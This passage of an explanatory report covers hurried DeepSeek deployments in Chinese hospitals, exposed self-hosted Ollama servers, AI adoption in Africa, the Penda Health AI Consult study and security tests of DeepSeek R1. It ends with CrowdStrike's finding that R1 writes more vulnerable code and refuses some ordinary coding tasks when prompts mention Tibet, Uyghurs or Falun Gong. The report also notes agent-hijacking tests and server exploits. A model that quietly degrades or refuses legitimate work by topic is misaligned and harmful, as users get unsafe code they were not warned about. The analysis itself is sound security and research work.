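Jiang and colleagues provide the best evidence of what hospitals used DeepSeek for and whether they checked it first. They took the top 100 hospitals in a 2023 national ranking. On 20 May and 28 June 2025, they searched each hospital's official website and its account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, for mentions of DeepSeek, AI or large language models. They excluded general articles about DeepSeek, staff training materials and plans that a hospital had not yet carried out. They merged a hospital's posts about the same system and used the date of the first post as the start date. One researcher classified every disclosure and another checked the work.

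The paper reports 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of the 100 hospitals. By 10 March, a month after the first deployment, 33 hospitals had 37 deployments. (The abstract wrongly gives the number of hospitals as 37.) At least 37 of the 58 ran on the hospital's own or private equipment, and the disclosures for the other 21 did not specify where they ran.

The researchers also searched two databases for studies that tested DeepSeek on clinical cases rather than exam questions, and found 27. The table compares the hospitals' intended uses for the model with the uses these studies tested. A deployment or study can appear in several rows.

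| Use | Share of 58 deployments | Share of 27 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 60% | 30% |
| Clinical documentation | 50% | 0% |
| Booking appointments | 48% | 0% |
| Advice on treatment and medication | 40% | 26% |
| Patient education | 10% | 44% |

Half of the deployments were meant to help with medical notes, a use that none of the 27 studies had tested. The first study appeared on 28 February, more than two weeks after hospitals began installing the model, and 20 of the studies came out after the start of May.

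None of the 27 studies tested a version that a hospital had deployed. A hospital may choose a smaller model, connect it to its own records or train it further on its own notes, so a good result for DeepSeek's standard model is fairly weak evidence that the assistant on a particular ward works well.

### What the hospitals checked

Only 21 of the 58 disclosures (36%) clearly mentioned an assessment before use. Thirteen (22%) gave results, and only five (9%) named any risks. None explained which cases the hospital had used, how it had tested the model or how it had calculated the score. One hospital reported requiring doctors to take final responsibility. Fudan University's children's hospital reported having a framework for monitoring the model in use but gave no details.

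Hospitals that published results reported 90–100% accuracy in diagnosis and 85–95% in treatment advice. Studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with known answers found 62–89%, and studies in which experts rated its treatment advice found 64–87%. Hospitals may have tested the model on easier cases or published only their successes, but nobody can tell without knowing their methods.

The studies' own figures are not very solid either. Most used invented cases, and the median study had only 21 of them. If a model gets 18 out of 21 cases right, its score is 86%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 65% and 95%. Jiang and colleagues also had to put different rating scales on a common footing, with the formula

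accuracy = (score − lowest possible score) ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

An average expert rating of 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4.5 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 87.5%. This percentage measures how much the experts liked the answers, not the share of answers that were right.

Hospitals may have run checks that they didn't disclose, since their WeChat posts are written for patients and the public, and confidentiality agreements may limit what they can publish. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but still believe that most of the hospitals skipped a comprehensive assessment, because so little time passed between the model's release and its use. This argument is convincing for the hospitals that announced a deployment in February, but less so for those that waited until June. The researchers also suspect that checks were worse at hospitals outside the top 100, which is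 plausible, but they don't have the data to show it.

Later studies are numerous but mostly weak. In *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reviewed 353 studies published up to November 2025 and rated two-thirds of them low-quality and 7% high-quality. They found no randomised trials that measured whether patients did better.

### How much doctors use it

A hospital can announce that it has deployed DeepSeek without its doctors using it. *Large-scale Local Deployment of DeepSeek-R1 in Pilot Hospitals in China* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is an early national survey, but pilot hospitals are unlikely to be typical. *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent survey of 571 medical professionals at 102 institutions in all 31 of mainland China's provinces and regions. In it, 43%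 of respondents said that their institution had deployed DeepSeek. The share was 48% in the wealthier east, 29% in central China and 23% in the west, so the model had spread least in the regions with the greatest shortages.

Four-fifths of the 571 respondents had never used DeepSeek to help write clinical notes. Lack of access at work can explain only part of this. About 247 respondents worked somewhere that had deployed DeepSeek, and only 121 of all respondents had ever used it for notes. Even if all 121 were among the 247, about half of the people with access had not tried it for this purpose. Liu and colleagues recruited through professional networks and online platforms, which probably attracted people interested in AI, so use among ordinary doctors may be lower still. The newsletter ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* takes a similar view of DeepSeek's adoption across China.

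Some hospitals report large savings in staff time. The letter *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) mentions a 40-fold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up. The Wire China describes a hospital in Xuzhou that claimed its automated calls had cut seven hours of follow-up work to ten minutes. That is a 42-fold gain, so the two reports may well concern the same system. Neither report shows whether the calls catch as many problems as a nurse would.

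### "Too fast, too soon"

In spring 2025, researchers in China warned in the medical journal *JAMA* that hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". One of them was Wong Tien Yin, an ophthalmologist who founded Tsinghua University's group of medical schools. Shen reported that they feared doctors would come to trust plausible but false answers, and that careful doctors would have to verify the model's output when time was short.

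Wong considers medical AI essential for China. He told The Wire China that his worst fear was a tragic accident that would destroy trust in language models and set back their use in health care by years.

Hospitals had installed DeepSeek on their own premises to protect patient data, but the researchers also warned that this "shifts security responsibilities to individual healthcare facilities", many of which lack the means to meet them.

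### What local installation protects

A hospital that runs R1 itself does not have to send patients' records to DeepSeek or depend on the company's survival, prices or terms. The hospitals were right to value these advantages, which the one-dollar services do not offer.

However, all the copies share any faults in the model's weights, so a single fault could appear in hundreds of hospitals at once. Such faults could include a tendency to write insecure code, weak resistance to hijacking, or errors learned from poisoned medical text.

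Local installation can also concentrate data. Lv and colleagues list a collection of more than 2.5 billion medical records, and over ten disease databases built from it, as features of the DeepSeek installation at Xiangya Hospital in Changsha. Such a collection is valuable to both researchers and thieves. An intruder who reached the model might also be able to reach the records, depending on the permissions the hospital set, which hospitals rarely publish.

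### Servers open to the internet

A hospital needs a program to load the weights, take in questions and return answers. One popular free program, Ollama, does not require a password by default. This is harmless on a machine that nobody else can reach. But if someone opens the program to the internet, for instance so that doctors can use it from home, any stranger who finds the address can use it too. Specialised search engines list such machines, so the address is easy to find. The stranger can then run up the hospital's computing costs, change the program's settings or, as *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) points out, delete the model. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS warned in *Ollama Unauthorized Access Vulnerability Due to Improper Configuration (CNVD-2025-04094)* that attackers were already exploiting the weakness.

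About a week after R1's release, the security company UpGuard found some 7,000 internet addresses with an open Ollama program, 700 of which were running a DeepSeek model. China had 171 of the 700, more than any other country, according to Hackread's *7,000 Exposed Ollama APIs Leave DeepSeek AI Models Wide Open to Attack*. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys later counted 175,000 open Ollama servers running any model, nearly a third of them in China. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that 48% of the servers had models that could call tools, for example to run code or fetch data, so an attacker who took one over could use those tools as well as read the model's answers.

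The Chinese security company Qianxin (2025) reported in February 2025 that 88.9% of the privately installed models it monitored were open to anyone on the internet, with no login. Qianxin obtained this figure from a platform that maps machines on the internet. A model on a hospital's closed internal network would not normally appear there, so the figure cannot be applied to all private installations. It more likely means that owners of private models reachable from outside have usually neglected to require a login.

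The number of Chinese hospitals with an open DeepSeek server is unknown. None of these counts separates hospitals from companies, universities and hobbyists, and not all hospitals use Ollama. The PLA General Hospital in Beijing, for example, runs DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips with different software. At least one hospital probably has an open server, given how quickly hospitals installed the model and how few security staff many of them have.

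### Late updates

Programs like Ollama have flaws of their own, which the hospital has to fix. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (May 2026) relayed a warning about a flaw called "Bleeding Llama". An attacker, who needs no password, sends Ollama a model file that overstates the size of its contents. Ollama uses the stated size without checking it and reads past the end of the file into adjacent memory, which may contain sensitive information. On a hospital's server, that could include text a doctor has just pasted in.

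A large Beijing hospital probably has someone who will notice such a warning and install the fix, but a county hospital that bought a ready-made machine may not.

### No documented harm so far

As of early December 2026, no public report has traced a patient's injury or a theft of medical records to a hospital's DeepSeek installation. Wang and Zhou searched China's public database of court judgments in 2025 and found no malpractice dispute caused by medical AI software.

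Several reported cases of AI misdiagnosis were invented. According to one story that spread online, a Beijing court had heard China's first AI misdiagnosis case on 13 March 2025, with a family claiming 3 million yuan from a hospital, a software company and a doctor. The story included the court's name and each side's arguments, but the case did not exist. In another false report, a patient in Shanghai nearly died after an AI model misdiagnosed pneumonia.

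The lack of real cases is mildly reassuring, because if DeepSeek had caused frequent and obvious injuries in hundreds of hospitals, some would probably have become public. But the search covered only the first months of use, and lawsuits take time. A patient may also never learn that a model contributed to a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis carries the doctor's signature. Stolen records can be just as hard to trace, especially if the hospital doesn't log who used the server.

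If a case reaches court, Wang and Zhou expect the hospital and its doctors to bear most of the liability. Chinese rules treat AI as an aid, so the doctor remains responsible for the decision. A court would ask whether a reasonable doctor would have accepted the model's advice. A hospital that installs a model without training its staff or maintaining the system could also be liable. DeepSeek faces much less legal risk because it has told users that its answers are for reference only.

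### What Chinese regulators require

Several rules already applied when R1 came out. In 2022, the health authorities banned the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically in online medicine. Hunan province repeated the ban in February 2025, in a notice to pharmacies that accept public health insurance. National rules from 2023 regulate companies that provide generative AI to the public, but Jiang and colleagues criticise these rules for placing few duties on hospitals that use the technology.

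Medical device rules cover some hospital software, but a general model can fall outside them. Wang and Zhou explain that, under 2021 guidelines, software counts as a medical device if it processes data from medical devices, such as scans or heart traces, for a medical purpose. Software that handles only the symptoms patients report or the written conclusions of a report does not count. A model that suggests a diagnosis from an X-ray would therefore normally need registration, but one that suggests the same diagnosis from the radiologist's report might not, even though a wrong suggestion could harm the patient just as much.

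In March 2025, legal, ethical and engineering experts issued the first guidance specifically on DeepSeek. They advised hospitals to assess whether it met a real medical need, whether their data and equipment were good enough, and whether its use would be legal and ethical before installing it. The advice was sound but not binding, and at least 300 hospitals had already started installing it.

The government's main response was a joint policy issued by the National Health Commission and four other agencies on 20 October 2025 and printed in the commission's official gazette, *国家卫生健康委员会公报* (2025). The agencies want AI to be widely used for diagnosis and patient services by 2027. By 2030, they want nearly all primary care to have AI assistance, and hospitals at the upper two levels to generally use AI to read scans and support treatment decisions.

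The same policy calls for closer supervision. Officials are to sort medical AI by purpose and risk, write standards for evaluating it, monitor models in use and have developers file large medical models with the authorities. They are also to control who may use clinical data. This partly meets what Jiang and colleagues asked for, but the agencies did not list the tests a hospital must pass before it switches on a model. They aim to have the standards largely complete by 2030, three years after the date for widespread use.

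Local authorities are now carrying out the policy. The Xinjiang Health Commission's *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）*, a three-year plan for the region, promotes routine use of AI diagnosis in local clinics. In 2026 the national health commission also encouraged urban community clinics to try AI for diagnosis, checking prescriptions and writing notes, according to gmt8press' *National Health Commission* (2026). These clinics have the greatest need for help and usually the fewest people to maintain a server.

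Beijing has gone furthest in testing medical models. The Beijing Municipal Health Commission's *医疗人工智能应用评测体系简介*, a short introduction to the city's testing scheme, describes a centre that evaluates them independently. Applicants connect their models to the centre's platform, which tests them on suitable tasks, and experts review the results. The centre has more than 70 tasks in six areas, including medical knowledge, ethics and specialist treatment decisions, and completed its tests for chest surgery first. These evaluations could supply the independent evidence missing from the hospitals' announcements. None of the six areas covers the security of the computer that runs the model, so a hospital would still have to check for itself that its server is password-protected.

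## Free AI in Africa and other under-resourced places

The DeepSeek models that Chinese hospitals installed are also free in Ethiopia and Cuba, as is the company's chatbot. One fear is that free AI will spread in the places least able to check it. People who cannot pay for another product would use the free one, their clinics and ministries would build it into their work, and nobody there would have the skills to notice a fault or the money to replace the model. Researchers have studied the first step by estimating how many people in poor countries use chatbots and which ones they choose. They have also tested one AI tool in a network of Kenyan clinics. The other steps are inferred, though some are plausible.

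### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Windows computers send Microsoft anonymised data about how people use them, known as telemetry, unless the user opts out. Microsoft's researchers use this data to count visitors to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how they turn the count into an estimate of the share of a country's 15- to 64-year-olds who use AI:

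AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

In a hypothetical country, 20% of Windows users use AI and the figure for computers is 0.2. Multiplying the two gives 4% of people using AI on a computer. If people there browse the web 1.5 times as much on phones as on computers, the researchers assume that 1.5 times as many use AI on phones, which makes 6%. They add the two percentages and subtract the expected share of people who do both (4% × 6%, or about 0.2%) to get 9.8%.

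This method gives figures for 147 economies, including many that other rankings leave out, but it is weakest in the poorest ones. The researchers set a minimum of 0.1 for the computer figure to avoid unrealistically low results, so the estimate for a country with very few computers depends partly on a number they chose. Where most people go online by phone, the estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that phones account for the same share of AI use as of web browsing, which Misra and colleagues admit is difficult to validate. Ethiopia had too little data for its own estimate, so they pooled it with seven other countries, including Sudan and Tanzania, and gave all eight the same figure.

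Other methods can give very different estimates. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares a survey finding that 97.5% of online Kenyan adults had used an AI tool in the past month with Microsoft's estimate of 8.7%. Microsoft counts everyone of working age, online or not, but this explains only a small part of the difference, because Misra and colleagues' earlier estimate for Kenyans with internet access was only 22%. The survey may have reached unusually keen users, and Microsoft may miss much of what Kenyans do on their phones.

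### DeepSeek's share in Africa and elsewhere

In January 2026 Microsoft used its telemetry to estimate DeepSeek's share of the AI market in each country. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives exact shares for only four countries and maps the others in bands, such as 11–15% and 16–20%.

News reports give different figures for Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (Criddle, 2026), a Financial Times article citing Microsoft's research, gives 18% for Ethiopia and 17% for Zimbabwe. *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, an Associated Press story on ClickOrlando, puts both countries at 11–14%, together with Uganda and Niger. The Financial Times figures are probably right, because a summary by Global Advisors (2026) places Ethiopia and Zimbabwe in the 16–20% band and only Uganda and Niger at 11–14%.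 The Associated Press may have merged the two groups.

A large share of a small market can still mean few people, so the last column below multiplies DeepSeek's share by Microsoft's estimate of how many people use any AI service. This assumes that "market share" means share of users, which Microsoft does not specify.

| Country | DeepSeek's market share | People aged 15–64 who use any AI | Implied share who use DeepSeek |
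|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 56% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Cuba | 49% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Russia | 43% | 8.0% | 3.4% |
| Zimbabwe | 16–20% | 7.6% | 1.2–1.5% |
| Ethiopia | 16–20% | 6.8% | 1.1–1.4% |

By these figures, little more than 1% of working-age Ethiopians used DeepSeek in late 2025. Some of the higher shares are also uncertain, as Misra and colleagues warn that their data are limited for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China.

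Microsoft also estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times higher than in other regions. The comparison presumably leaves out China, where DeepSeek has most of the market, but Microsoft does not explain which regions it included or how it measured use. The estimate is good evidence that DeepSeek is more popular in Africa than in Europe or North America, where Microsoft found little use of it, but not that DeepSeek leads the African market, since even a 20% share would leave 80% to its rivals.

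### Why people choose DeepSeek

Price is one reason people in poor countries choose DeepSeek. It charges no subscription fee and does not ask for a credit card, which many of them do not have. But ChatGPT also has a free version, so price alone cannot explain why someone in Harare would pick DeepSeek over it.

Politics explains at least part of DeepSeek's popularity in Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran. Microsoft notes that DeepSeek grew most in places where American services face restrictions or where access to foreign technology is limited. A Cuban student who cannot open an account with an American company may use DeepSeek regardless of price. In Africa, Huawei and other Chinese companies have promoted DeepSeek through partnerships and telecom services. The Associated Press reports that DeepSeek is often popular where Chinese phones are. It is the default chatbot on widely available Chinese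 models, and many of its users may never have compared it with other chatbots.

Microsoft's interests are another reason for caution. It sells a competing assistant, works closely with OpenAI and has banned its employees from using DeepSeek. Its president, Brad Smith, told Criddle that Chinese government subsidies let DeepSeek undercut American companies, and that development banks should help pay for data centres and electricity in Africa. A study showing China ahead in Africa helps Smith make that case. The estimates may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them against the original telemetry.

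Bright Simons of IMANI, a think tank in Ghana, told Criddle that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa. But he agreed that cost matters, and said that Africans who cannot afford expensive products have to turn to open models such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese ones. Some also use smaller models made in Africa, including South Africa's InkubaLM.

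### A gap that free chatbots have not closed

The gap in AI adoption between what Microsoft calls the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries, has grown in every period since DeepSeek released R1. If price were the main obstacle, a good free chatbot should have helped poorer countries catch up. The second-quarter 2026 figures come from a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), and the first-quarter figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

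| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Over late 2025 and early 2026, AI use grew at almost the same proportional rate in the North (26%) and the South (24%), but the South started from a much lower level. Measured in percentage points, use grew faster in the North, as Microsoft reported, at nearly twice the South's pace in late 2025 and more than twice in early 2026.

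The bigger obstacle is probably lack of internet access. According to Microsoft, 66% of people in the Global South are online, compared with 90% in the North. Misra and colleagues found that 12% of working-age Zambians used AI, but 34% of those with internet access did. In the 15 least-connected countries that they could estimate separately, 23% of people with internet access used AI, slightly more than the 20% average elsewhere. A survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also found strong demand. Desmarais (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* that young people in the Global South were taking up AI faster than those in the North. Desmarais presents this as contradicting Microsoft, but both can be true if many non-users are older or offline.

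People already online in Zambia are probably richer and better educated than those offline, so the next million to get online may use AI less. Still, these figures suggest that a free model mostly reaches people who can already pay for a phone and data.

### From personal use to institutions

None of this shows that African clinics or ministries have adopted DeepSeek. Microsoft's telemetry does not distinguish a nurse asking about a drug dose from a teenager doing homework. If the nurse pastes a patient's notes into DeepSeek, the clinic has a shadow AI problem, but the clinic has not connected the model to its records.

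The figures could also miss institutional use. A ministry that ran DeepSeek's model on its own server would not appear as a visitor to DeepSeek's website, and a clinic whose software supplier had built the model into its product would not either. But the fact that some Ethiopians use the chatbot does not show that clinics in Ethiopia have adopted the model, because many of the Chinese hospitals that adopted it quickly had money, technical staff and state encouragement.

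### An AI safety net in Nairobi's clinics

The best evidence from an African institution comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in Nairobi that see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and one year of supervised practice. They see everything from coughs to chronic disease, often with few tests available.

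*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study by Penda and OpenAI of AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside Penda's electronic record system. Ten of the 18 authors work for Penda, seven for OpenAI and one for Nairobi County.

Penda's first version required clinicians to click a button for advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The version in the study ran automatically whenever a clinician finished an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. The software sent the model the notes so far, along with Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of good responses. The model returned a colour and an explanation. Green meant no concern, yellow offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore, and red produced a warning that the clinician had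 to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician always made the final decision. In one case, a red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Independent physicians looked for errors in notes from which Penda had removed the patients' identities. The table shows how much less often they found errors among clinicians with AI Consult. Korom and colleagues also report how many visits it took, on average, to avoid one error. Together the two numbers give a rough error rate without the tool:

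error rate without the tool = (1 ÷ visits per error avoided) ÷ relative reduction

For treatment, this is (1 ÷ 13.9) ÷ 0.13, or about 55%.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Approximate rate without the tool | Approximate rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
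| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

Korom and colleagues estimate that, across all of Penda's clinics, AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. But the physicians still found a treatment error in nearly half of the visits with AI Consult, so it is not a replacement for better training and equipment.

It is less clear whether patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a clinic get better anyway, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect this way. The physicians also judged the notes rather than the visits, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it is, especially for history-taking.

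OpenAI had an obvious interest in a good result, so having independent physicians rate the visits was a useful safeguard. The physicians were stricter than the AI models that also rated them. Their ratings showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 22% in the ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

### What made it work at Penda

Penda was unusually well prepared. It had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier system of simple automated reminders had raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Before introducing the new tool, Penda reviewed 100 cases from the first version and found no unsafe advice. Its clinical and IT staff then tested the new version extensively, which included trying to make it fail.

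They found problems that a clinic without such staff might have missed. When a clinician acknowledged a red warning, the software could start another review before the clinician had finished writing, which led to a series of inappropriate warnings. Early versions also required more detail about patients' histories than clinicians could realistically record. Penda fixed the first problem by changing when the software called the model, and the second mainly by rewriting the instructions. The benefits grew after Penda encouraged clinicians to use the tool, and Korom and colleagues consider that effort essential to the tool's success.

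The study measured clinical errors, clinicians' opinions and patients' recovery. Patient safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm, but the study did not test how well AI Consult would resist an attacker. The model could only advise, so an attacker's bad advice would have harmed a patient only if a clinician followed it. A clinician would be less likely to notice if the attacker removed a red warning, since a green tick gives no reason to look further.

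### Clinics supported by donors

Few clinics have Penda's experience, but some may soon get outside help. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and their communities by 2028, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). The programme began in Rwanda and, HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) reported, was to expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria.

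OpenAI estimates that sub-Saharan Africa is short about 5.6 million health workers. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, notes that the programme came about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the main American aid agency. Spread evenly, the $50 million comes to $50,000 per clinic, part of it in technology and support instead of cash, which could pay for a useful AI assistant but not many nurses.

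Rwanda is a sensible place to start because its government has already invested in health data. In April 2025 it opened a National Health Intelligence Centre, which uses AI and up-to-date health data to improve services (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre*, 2026). In July 2026 allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still listed Horizon 1000 among the foundation's major projects there. As of early December, there seems to be no public count of the clinics Horizon 1000 has reached, so it is too early to judge its results.

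In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, reports that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, expects the sum to grow but does not think AI can make up for the billions governments have cut from global health. Rinaldi (2026), in *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA per salvare la salute*, mentions a $200 million partnership between the foundation and Anthropic.

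At a meeting in Rwanda in July, Bill Gates warned that health inequality will deepen if Africa gets AI only after richer countries have benefited, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). Delay means patients go on receiving poor care in the meantime, but it could also let hospitals with more staff and money find some of the AI's faults first.

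A clinic can become as dependent on a donor's gift as on a company's loss leader, even though the donor does not expect to earn the money back from the clinic. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement who would pay for the models after 2028 or who would check their security.

### Open models as an alternative

A clinic could avoid relying on a donor or a foreign supplier by running an open-weight model itself. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* (2026), written by researchers in China, argues that open models could reduce inequality between health systems. Suppliers of closed models can block whole countries, refuse local payment cards and charge for every use. A clinic can also adapt an open model to local needs.

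The paper compares models mainly from documents and published studies, so it supports the argument but does not show that patients in poor regions have benefited. It also acknowledges that open models are cheap to license but expensive to set up, so a poor clinic might find a paid service cheaper than an open model. Hospitals and health ministries are more likely to benefit, because they can share one installation among many sites.

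### Who would notice a fault?

The claim that poor institutions cannot vet AI rests mostly on indirect evidence. Neither Microsoft nor Penda counted the security staff in clinics or public offices. A region short of 5.6 million health workers probably does not have a security specialist in every village clinic. Microsoft also estimates that 48% of people in the Global South have basic digital skills, compared with 70% in the North. But a clinic may get help from its ministry, its software supplier or a charity, which a count of its own staff would miss.

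Money helps institutions test AI tools, but their willingness to test matters too, and richer institutions do not set a very high standard. Most of China's leading hospitals that installed DeepSeek published no evidence of having tested it first. Penda, which works in a much poorer country, published far more about its checks.

In the Penda figures, AI Consult prevented a treatment error in about 7 of every 100 visits. As a rough estimate, if all errors were equally serious, a faulty model would have to cause more than 7 new errors per 100 visits before patients were better off without it. An ordinary flaw that led to bad advice once in a thousand visits would do far less harm than that, so a clinic with poor care and no alternative has good reason to accept an imperfect tool.

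This calculation is much less reassuring about a deliberate attack. An attacker could choose the most dangerous errors, such as hiding a drug allergy, or steal the records without changing any advice. If 1,000 clinics used the same model with the same instructions, one fault could also affect them all at once. Each clinic might see only one or two odd cases and attribute them to chance.

Replacing the model would be easier in some clinics than in others. Penda designed AI Consult to work with any general model, so Penda could switch suppliers without rebuilding its record system. It would still have to test the new model and probably adjust the instructions that determine when a red warning appears. A clinic that received its assistant from a donor might not have the staff to do this or the money for another subscription. This is also an inference, because no clinic in the Penda study had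 to give up its model.

Donors could solve part of this problem fairly cheaply by paying for one team to check the tools for every clinic. One percent of Horizon 1000's budget would be $500,000, or $500 per clinic. That is far too little for each clinic to hire its own specialist but enough for a small shared team. The team could compare reports from all the clinics and notice patterns that no single clinic would see. It could also keep a second model tested and ready in case the first became unsafe or unavailable.

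## Security tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models

Two American organisations have looked for faults in DeepSeek's models, which hundreds of Chinese hospitals now use. CrowdStrike, a cyber-security company, tested whether R1 writes less secure software when a request mentions a subject that is politically sensitive in China. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how easily hidden instructions could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models. Both ran the downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so their results also apply to hospitals that run the models on their own machines.

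### CrowdStrike's coding experiment

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks from ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. The researchers gave R1 each task in 121 contexts by changing one sentence of the system prompt. The plain version told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added, for example, that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the researchers sent every prompt five times:

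50 tasks × 121 contexts × 5 runs = 30,250 responses per model

The added details were irrelevant to the task, so an unbiased model should have written equally secure code in every context.

A second AI model rated the code on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person at CrowdStrike graded 85 randomly chosen responses to check these ratings, and found that the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

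With no added context, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. For every 1,000 tasks, that is

(0.272 − 0.190) × 1,000 = 82 more vulnerable programs

CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. The exact figure is 43%.

The two rates may not measure the same severity. CrowdStrike describes the 19% as "vulnerable code" but the 27.2% as code with "severe vulnerabilities", and does not give the cut-off score for either. It probably used the same cut-off for both, since it calculates the increase from one to the other. If the 19% includes code with only minor flaws, the rate of severe flaws without the Tibetan context was below 19%, and the true increase was larger than 82 per 1,000.

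### How solid the result is

Each context produced 250 responses, so 27.2% represents 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. Chance would seldom produce a gap of 20 in any one context, but it could easily do so once or twice among 121, and CrowdStrike chose which example to publish. The company reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong had statistically significant effects, but gives no margins of error.

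The judge's mistakes are less of a problem than they may seem. If it is equally likely to misjudge secure and vulnerable code, its mistakes make the contexts look more alike than they are:

measured difference = true difference × (2 × accuracy − 1)

If the judge is 91% accurate, a true difference of 10 percentage points would be measured as 8.2. The judge's mistakes could create a false effect only if it rated code more harshly in some contexts than in others, for instance because the code contained the word "Tibet".

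The contexts included a government organization and a healthcare provider, but CrowdStrike did not publish separate results for either, though it probably has plenty of data on both. The total of 121 contexts fits a design that combined 12 general settings with nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each list, and then added 13 named organizations. If that was the design, R1 wrote 2,250 programs for various healthcare providers. Publishing those results would help hospitals much more than the Tibetan example does.

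CrowdStrike also has a commercial reason to publicise alarming flaws, but its account is fairly restrained. The company praises R1 as a capable coding model, lists every context it tried and stresses that the trigger words do not always produce insecure code. Anyone with enough computing power can download R1 and repeat the experiment. The selective reporting of results is a better reason for caution than the company's motives.

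### Two websites and a refusal

In one test, the researchers asked R1 to write code that handles PayPal payments. Given no other context, it wrote a secure program. When they added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, it produced invalid code that contained passwords or similar secrets and handled users' data insecurely. Its response still described the code as following "PayPal's best practices".

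The researchers also asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and a page for administrators, but the site never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anybody could open the administrators' page and see the members' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, while the sites R1 built for a football fan club had much milder ones. This comparison is less controlled than the main experiment because the Uyghur prompt contained several trigger words at once.

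R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always agreed. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it sometimes planned the program in detail there, then replied that it could not help. The test used no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model's weights. A hospital or company that runs R1 locally to avoid depending on DeepSeek therefore still gets some of DeepSeek's restrictions.

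### Why the flaw was probably unintended

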